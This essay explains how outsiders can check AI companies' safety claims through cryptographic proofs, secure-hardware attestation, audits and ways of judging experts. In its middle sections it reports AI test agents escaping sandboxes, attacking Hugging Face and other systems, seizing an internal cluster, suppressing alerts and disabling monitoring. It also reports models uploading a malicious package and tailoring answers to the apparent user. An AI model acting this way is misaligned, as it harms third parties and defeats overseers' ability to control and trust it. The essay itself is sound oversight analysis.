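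By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard, but a reply that someone has cut short still passes. This could hide a failure in a refusal test, because a harmful answer that opens with a warning looks like a refusal if it is cut after the first sentence. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it ends. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would completely reveal a secret model, so Solberg intends it for models that are already public.

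Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper, reports that an older system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. With sampling, the computer committed to the whole calculation in under six thousandths of a second, then revealed only the values along one path through the model.

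### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware can provide similar evidence with much less computation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off area of a computer designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the chip records what software runs, so users can get this information from the chip instead of relying on its operator. The chip's signed record is called an attestation.

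Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests like this:

1. The chip hashes the software in the secure area and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of a testing program whose code is public.
3. The company sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the secure area can read them.
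4. The program runs the test and releases only the final score. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the program posts it in a public log.
5. When customers use the model on secure hardware, the program checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and attaches evidence to each reply.

Secure hardware hides the model from the auditor and the questions from the company, so the company can't train on them. Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three tests. They had to compress the model to fit it in the secure area. The compressed model got 51% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. The rates of toxic output were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The design lets a company deploy the full model after an audit of a compressed one, so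 an auditor would need separate evidence that the two behave alike.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind used the approach to test a commercial model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite, on confidential questions, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The secure environment was part of Google's own cloud service, so a skeptic might want the test repeated on another company's hardware.

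The table compares the systems whose costs are public.

| System | Largest model | Cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | About 1 million parameters | 46 minutes per token for a smaller language model | The cryptography and the checking program |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | 8 billion, compressed | 48 times the price per token on an ordinary AI chip | The maker of the secure hardware |
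| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 70 to 95 times the normal chip time | The cryptography and the checking program |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the normal running time | The cryptography and the checking program |

Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure AI chips could let their attestation method run with about five times the normal amount of computing. Attestation would then need much less computing than a cryptographic proof. Unlike a proof, however, it depends on the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure chips. An auditor could run the same test on hardware from several manufacturers so that each reader can choose which manufacturer to trust, but a flaw in any of the chips could leak the model or the test questions.

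### What a proven score leaves open

With either kind of evidence, a company could show that a particular model refused 376 of 400 particular prompts. This would rule out an invented score, and adding a hash commitment would also rule out secretly changing the prompts afterwards. The evidence wouldn't show that the test is valid, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

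The evidence also doesn't automatically cover the product that customers use. A company could prove a score for one model and serve another, unless customers can get proof that the tested model produced their replies. Proving every reply would take a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest challenging randomly chosen replies. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it. Even then, a proof about the model may not cover the filters, tools and instructions around it, which also affect safety.

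*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a system that uses attestation to prove that a developer ran a particular open-source safeguard before an AI agent replied. It warns that users can still be deceived about safety, and proving that a safeguard ran does not prove that it worked.

For the outside-test claim, these methods let testers use secret questions and confirm which model they tested. If they don't find a dangerous capability, the model may still have it. Secure hardware might eventually help by letting outsiders examine a model's internal activity without receiving a copy of the model. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed trial of internal tests builds on research into that kind of access.

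For the framework claim, a hash of each version would reveal whether a company had changed the text without changing the version number. Attestation could support part of the isolation claim by showing that a test ran inside a particular sandbox, but it couldn't show that nobody ran the model outside one.

### Whether proofs create misplaced trust

Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification can undermine accountability. To build a verification system, researchers have to turn a complicated question about governance into one that a computer can answer, which requires assumptions that the field shares but hasn't examined. Paris, Moon and Guo conclude that existing methods contain systematic fallacies that dishonest developers can exploit to gain trust they don't deserve.

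The refusal test could have a loophole of this kind. A company could write 400 blunt requests that any recent model would refuse, commit to them in advance, publish a valid proof of a 99% score and advertise "cryptographically verified safety". The cryptography would work correctly, but the system relies on the test's author wanting to find failures.

Defenders of these tools can reply that without a proof, a company could publish the same easy test and also make up the score. A proof prevents the company from making up the score, but people still have to argue about the choice of test. Laypeople can join that argument if they can see the prompts. The tools' designers are often open about the limits, as South and colleagues were.

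This is a good defense of the tools, but it doesn't answer the concern about trust. A proof could still do harm if people who would have doubted an ordinary test score accept a proven one as evidence that the model is safe. Whether they do is an empirical question, and probably depends on how companies advertise their proofs. Paris, Moon and Guo want to keep verification, but with researchers from more disciplines working on it and combining technical methods with other kinds of checks.

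### Who checks the proof

A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 17 seconds without access to the model. A journalist could run this check, but would have to trust the checking program, which might have a bug that makes it accept false proofs. Anthropic has published the code, and the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the security of FlashProve's underlying method. But according to Solberg, the programs that carry out the method have only had ordinary testing.

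Announcements of new proof systems also need careful reading. In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable announced that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company was more cautious in its technical post, where it labeled the speed tests alpha (early) results from a single chip and listed two temporary limitations, including a cap of about 16,000 tokens.

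Most people will never run a checking program, but a system can protect them if a few others do. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created fake ones for Google and other sites. Someone used the fake Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran.

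Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that use hashes to make any later change detectable. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging. Website owners and monitoring services search the logs for certificates that nobody requested. Google found an unauthorized certificate for google.com this way in 2015, issued by a Symantec subsidiary. Unlike voters using ballot-marking devices, the billions of people who benefit from the logs don't have to check anything themselves.

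But public logs help only if someone checks them. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian company issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the technology company Cloudflare uses for one of its services. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

A public log of AI test results could work in a similar way, with rival companies and government institutes as monitors. Public agencies could refuse to buy a model that wasn't in the log. The monitors would have a harder job, though, because Google knew immediately that it hadn't requested the certificate, while a monitor who sees a 99% refusal rate has to study the test to find out whether the score means anything.

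Cryptocurrency exchanges have published proofs that covered only part of what customers needed to know. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, competitors began publishing "proof of reserves". An exchange can prove that it controls certain coins by signing a message with their secret keys. Some exchanges also let customers check that their balances were included in the total owed to customers. These reports generally left out the exchange's other debts, and an exchange could borrow coins for the day of the check. In March 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, warned investors that the reports were not audits and did not address an exchange's liabilities.

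An exchange can pay everyone it owes only if its assets cover its debts, so proving the assets alone doesn't show that it can pay. Similarly, an AI company could prove that its model has an excellent refusal rate while publishing nothing about how well the model can hack. A reader should ask which risks the company left out, as well as whether the proof is valid.

### When the proof is right but the headline is wrong

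Mathematics has the most reliable proof checking of any field, but readers still have to know what a proof is about. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That is roughly 325 papers, so people have to check the arguments in the other 400 or so by other means.

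Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so a reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI or its model about the reasoning. But the statement being proved is written in Lean's formal language, and Lean can't check whether it means the same as the headline.

Suppose a headline announces a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most two apart, such as 11 and 13. A careless author might write in Lean that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which p − q is at most 2. Lean's ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The pair 3 and 101 would qualify, because 3 − 101 equals 0, and so would 3 and any larger prime. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, which has almost nothing to do with the headline.

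A specialist can catch this kind of mistake by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Readers who can't do that can ask whether a mathematician outside the company has compared the formal statement with the announcement.

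## Claims about what happens inside a company

Nobody outside a company can watch its internal tests, so people without technical expertise can judge the claim "Our internal tests are isolated and monitored" only from facts that become public. Some of these facts became public in July 2026, after experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

### What California alleges and what OpenAI admits

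California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. According to Bonta, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", that its monitoring was robust, and that its sandboxes were strong enough to keep models from getting out and doing damage.

The state alleges that these assurances were misleading. It says OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off the models it was testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

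No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published or commissioned and said it had notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

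OpenAI has conceded some of the facts, though not that it deceived anyone. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that one of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. It also wrote that monitors reading the models' reasoning covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the tests that led to the attack. So "we monitor our models" was true of much of the company's work but not of those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

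The two sides also describe differently how OpenAI found out. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company became aware only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. OpenAI's published accounts give this sequence:

- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had broken into its servers.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
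- On July 19, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on its own systems.
- On July 20, OpenAI connected that activity to the attack.
- On July 21, it announced that its models were responsible.

In the July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. The same post described the test environment as "highly isolated" and reported that models had got out of it. By either account, the attack was public before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI's internal messages from that week might show whether it would have.

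### How inside facts reach the public

Facts about a company's internal work can come out in at least six ways.

| Route | What a lay checker gets | How late | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injured party | Evidence of the damage, often without the cause | Days, in the July attack | The victim, by keeping quiet |
| Company disclosure | The account the company chooses to give | About eight weeks after OpenAI's first warning signs | The company |
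| Mandatory incident report | In California, only an anonymized yearly summary | 15 days for the state, up to a year or more for the public | Legislators, by setting a high threshold |
| Whistleblower | What one insider saw | Anything from days to years | The employer, by threatening dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Court discovery | Internal documents and sworn testimony, if they become public | Months to years | A judge who seals the documents, or parties who settle |
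| Legislative hearing | Answers given in public | Weeks to months | The majority party |

Hugging Face was the fastest, announcing the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of detecting it and before anyone had publicly identified the model involved. It didn't need OpenAI's permission, and it had a good reason to speak because its users might need to replace their passwords and access keys.

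This route works only if there is a victim who notices. Hugging Face, an AI company, used AI to detect the intrusion, but smaller organizations may be less well equipped. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, cites press reports that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Some incidents have no outside victim. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, and only OpenAI could have reported that.

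### What companies choose to disclose

OpenAI's first accounts were short. On the day Hugging Face published a 23-page report, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). Its full report came out on August 26, along with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks. The two nonprofits had received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their private reasoning, and found that 700 agents had taken part in the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened.

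Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

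Admissions like these are more credible than assurances, because a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing incident. They are good evidence that the incidents happened, but much weaker evidence that there were no others. In July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped a test environment. The article warned that the others' silence proved little. By September, Meta and Google had both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

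OpenAI has since made its promises about monitoring more specific. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The public can't check whether OpenAI follows either rule, but a single log or witness could show that it had broken one, which is an improvement on the earlier promise of "robust monitoring". The rules also work only if the monitors stay on. According to Boone's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

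### Incident reports that nobody has to file

California's SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED explains that OpenAI didn't have to report the July attack because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The state agreed that the attack fell below the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

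Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong but unfinished law. By September, Pho reported, he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing his broader bill and signing the narrower one. Newsom had argued that the broader bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

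A high reporting threshold has an advantage, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company's servers isn't trivial, and regulators need that sort of early warning before someone gets hurt.

Even a report to the state would have told the public little, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state office that receives them will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The federal regulator, by contrast, publishes robotaxi crash reports. A similar public list of escapes from AI tests could give the date, the developer, the harm and the time it took to notice, while leaving out technical details that would help attackers.

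### Why insiders may stay silent

The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had information of public interest, but SB 53 might not have protected a member who reported it. The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and they must report it to the authorities or inside the company. Contractors don't qualify, nor do engineers in other roles who come across evidence in a log. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

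California's general whistleblower law protects more people, including employees who report suspected violations of other laws to the government. But it might not have helped in May, when an employee could have seen a danger without suspecting that anyone had broken a law. Neither law gives employees a general right to take documents to a journalist. Companies have a reasonable interest in that limit, since leaked details of a test environment could help an attacker. But it also means the public hears about a warning only if the official who receives it acts on it or speaks publicly.

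### Courts and legislatures

Attorneys general can demand documents that companies don't want to release. In August, the Alabama attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served a subpoena on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

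A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool, called discovery. Before trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. For the isolation claim, the useful documents would be the logs, the alerts and the messages in which staff discussed the warning signs. The public sees only what the parties file openly or present in court, and a settlement could end the case before they do either.

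The suit has already made public a count of more than 80 losses of control. To interpret that figure, readers need to know what OpenAI counted, because a harmless step outside a sandbox and the attack on Hugging Face could each count once. In late July, OpenAI had told the public about "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed passwords or keys on other services. The two statements may be consistent, since OpenAI's review was still going on in July and the category was narrower, but someone who relied on the July post would have underestimated the problem.

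Legislative hearings can produce answers faster than a trial. The House Democrats who sent OpenAI 23 questions couldn't call a hearing, but METR has testified to Congress about the industry in general. It said that many companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through written instructions, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. A legislator who hears that a test is "monitored" can therefore ask whether a person or a model does the monitoring, and how long it would take to stop the test.

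### Theranos

The blood-testing company Theranos shows how long outsiders can believe a false claim about a company's internal work, even with billions of dollars at stake. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and said its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, and a year later investors valued it at about $9 billion. But its own device handled only about 15 of the more than 200 tests it sold. It ran most of the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified to take small samples.

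Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two young laboratory employees at Theranos, saw the company's blood-testing device fail quality checks and raised the problem with managers. Shultz also complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and to regulators in New York. Both left in 2014.

The directors were in a poor position to check. Most were former politicians, diplomats and military leaders. One of them, the former secretary of state George Shultz, believed Holmes over his grandson Tyler. Holmes also controlled nearly all the votes, so the board couldn't have overruled her.

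A representative of the DeVos family, which invested $100 million in Theranos, testified that she had avoided looking too closely for fear that Elizabeth Holmes would exclude the family from the deal. Walgreens hired a laboratory expert, but Theranos wouldn't let him see its laboratory. Walgreens went ahead anyway because it feared losing the partnership to a competitor. Many people also took the famous directors and the other investors as a sign that somebody had checked.

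Theranos claimed it could run blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Google Ventures checked this directly, at almost no cost, by sending an employee to a Walgreens to take the test. The staff there wanted a full draw of blood from the arm, and the firm decided not to invest.

The journalist John Carreyrou began investigating Theranos after a tip from a pathologist and blogger who doubted its claims. He found former employees, including a laboratory director, and compared their accounts with internal emails and the experiences of doctors and patients. He also had his own blood tested by Theranos and an established laboratory, and several results disagreed. One person's results could differ by chance, but his fitted what the employees had told him. The *Wall Street Journal* published his first article in October 2015, two years after Theranos began testing patients.

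Theranos tried hard to stop the employees from talking. Its lawyers accused Shultz of revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defense. The courts took much longer than the newspaper, and Holmes didn't admit until her trial in 2021 that she had added drug companies' logos to reports Theranos had written itself. The jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her of the charges about patients.

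Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018) also describes two inspections of Theranos. In late 2013 an inspector toured the upstairs laboratory, which had ordinary commercial machines, and found only minor problems. The inspector didn't see Theranos's own devices, which were downstairs. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories and described what was wrong, so the next inspectors knew what to look for. They found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and Theranos later threw out two years of results from its device.

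## Deciding which auditors and experts to believe

Inspectors can miss serious problems, as the first one to visit Theranos did. Governments now want outsiders to inspect AI companies, and most people will know only what those inspectors report. They will have to decide which inspectors to believe without the knowledge to repeat the inspection.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople necessarily rely on experts blindly. Goldman (2001) was more optimistic in *Experts*. Suppose a driver is resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If the driver opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, they have good reason to stop believing the descriptions. Similarly, a novice who can't assess an expert's evidence may still be able to find out whether the expert was in a position to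 know.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree.

| Evidence | What the novice looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered | A practiced debater can seem better informed than he or she is |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | They may all be repeating one source |
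| Appraisals | Degrees, accreditation and what other experts think of each one | A whole profession may overrate itself |
| Interests | Whether either expert gains from a particular answer | Often both do, and a bias shared by a whole field is hard to see |
| Track record | Whether each expert's earlier statements proved true | Novices can seldom find the record |

An expert's interests are often the easiest of these to check. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't show that any particular analysis was wrong, since companies may have funded research mainly on their most promising drugs.

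Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Track records work less well for an auditor who says the risk of an AI catastrophe is low. Even if the true risk were 5% a year, there would be a 60% chance that ten years would pass without a catastrophe and the auditor would look right. It is better to judge AI auditors on smaller predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether a company's sandboxes will hold.

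Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they have reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a novice thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and an auditor approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. Approval is three times as likely for a safe system, so it raises the novice's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 75%. If a second, equally reliable auditor examines the system separately and also approves it, the two approvals together are nine times as likely for a safe system, and confidence rises to 90%. If the second auditor just repeats the first one's verdict, confidence stays at 75%.

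Goldman measures how strongly two experts' agreement supports a claim by multiplying two ratios. The first is how much more likely expert X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second is how much more likely expert Y is to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y would agree equally often whether X was right or wrong, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Ten news stories that all cite the same audit are therefore no better evidence than the audit itself.

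In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. For example, a large following is some evidence that an expert is reliable if the followers know the field well and chose carefully whom to follow.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offered more practical criteria in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that anyone with a basic education and internet access can ask about four things:

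- Expertise: does the person have training in the field and do current research in it?
- Honesty: does the person have a conflict of interest, or a history of misleading people?
- Responsibility: does the person share data, submit to peer review and stop repeating claims that others have refuted?
- Consensus: do most experts in the field agree?

Anderson applied the criteria to climate science, which has a large research community and a clear consensus. Critics object that applying such criteria properly also takes expertise. A novice can't tell whether someone is repeating a refuted claim without knowing whether the refutation succeeded. The objection is serious for AI, which has no settled consensus about the largest risks and no standard qualification for auditors. It matters less for simple factual questions, such as whether an auditor owns shares in the company.

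### How well laypeople judge a debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested whether laypeople can find the truth by listening to experts argue. Judges answered difficult questions about stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

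The judges' mistakes also had different causes. In the debates, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the debater arguing for the truth. With a single expert, 52% came from the expert hiding the relevant evidence. More skill should reduce an honest debater's mistakes, but it could make a single expert better at hiding evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with AI models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made it easier for judges to find the truth.

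In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The chatbots faced no opponent, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The story experiments made judging easier because one debater always argued for the truth and both could quote from a text that everyone accepted as genuine. Judges also had no strong feelings about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change instead. People who heard two AI models argue were 4 to 10 points more accurate than people who heard from one. Debate helped people with mainstream views more than skeptics, but it moved some skeptics toward the truth.

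A layperson who asks AI models for advice may also get different answers than an expert would. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically when the user appeared to work at an AI company.

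These experiments support giving a company's critics the same evidence its defenders have. A public argument about an AI company's safety is usually more like the single-expert condition, because the company has logs that its critics lack.

### Audits and levels of assurance

An audit is one way to give outsiders evidence about an AI company's claims. An outside body examines those claims with access to information that isn't public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that companies can't earn justified trust just by publishing more. Some of the relevant details would help thieves, attackers or competitors, and others mean little to non-specialists. And if the company alone decides what to publish, readers can't tell whether it left out or softened bad results. Somebody independent therefore has to see the confidential evidence.

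That is a convincing case that publication isn't enough, but publication is still necessary because readers need to know what the auditors examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
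| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a company that passes an AAL-2 audit could have deceived its auditors about something important. A reporter who reads that a company "passed an independent audit" should ask for the audit's level, or for the facts that would determine it.

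The proposal would have auditors examine internal models, security and how managers make decisions, as well as released products. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days. They would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient firm. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

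Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper also recommends strict rules for auditors, which self-interest wouldn't easily explain.

### What companies have agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

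The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. A journalist can check in January whether each company will name its auditor, but the name alone proves little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from rules requiring accredited auditors, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

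Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic has already gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), the METR team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares these researchers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research deep access for the narrower purpose of examining transcripts from the July 2026 attack.

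The comparison with banks is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR isn't independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

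Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need to talk to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who work and drink with a company's staff will find it hard to criticize their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who talk to employees every day learn more but also become closer to them. Replacing the team regularly would reduce the problem, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

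### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's published work gives some evidence of how independent it is in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, as low. The February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

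Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of eight claims. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as an ability to do harm unnoticed, and that serious misalignment hidden throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

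METR's researchers reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

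The headline "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate, but it would omit the most important part, which is why the risk is low. If the models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion doesn't carry over to more capable models. A reader who knows only the verdict might keep relying on it long after that reason no longer holds.

The reviewers had also read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but outsiders couldn't have learned that they weakened the company's case without a reviewer who had seen both versions.

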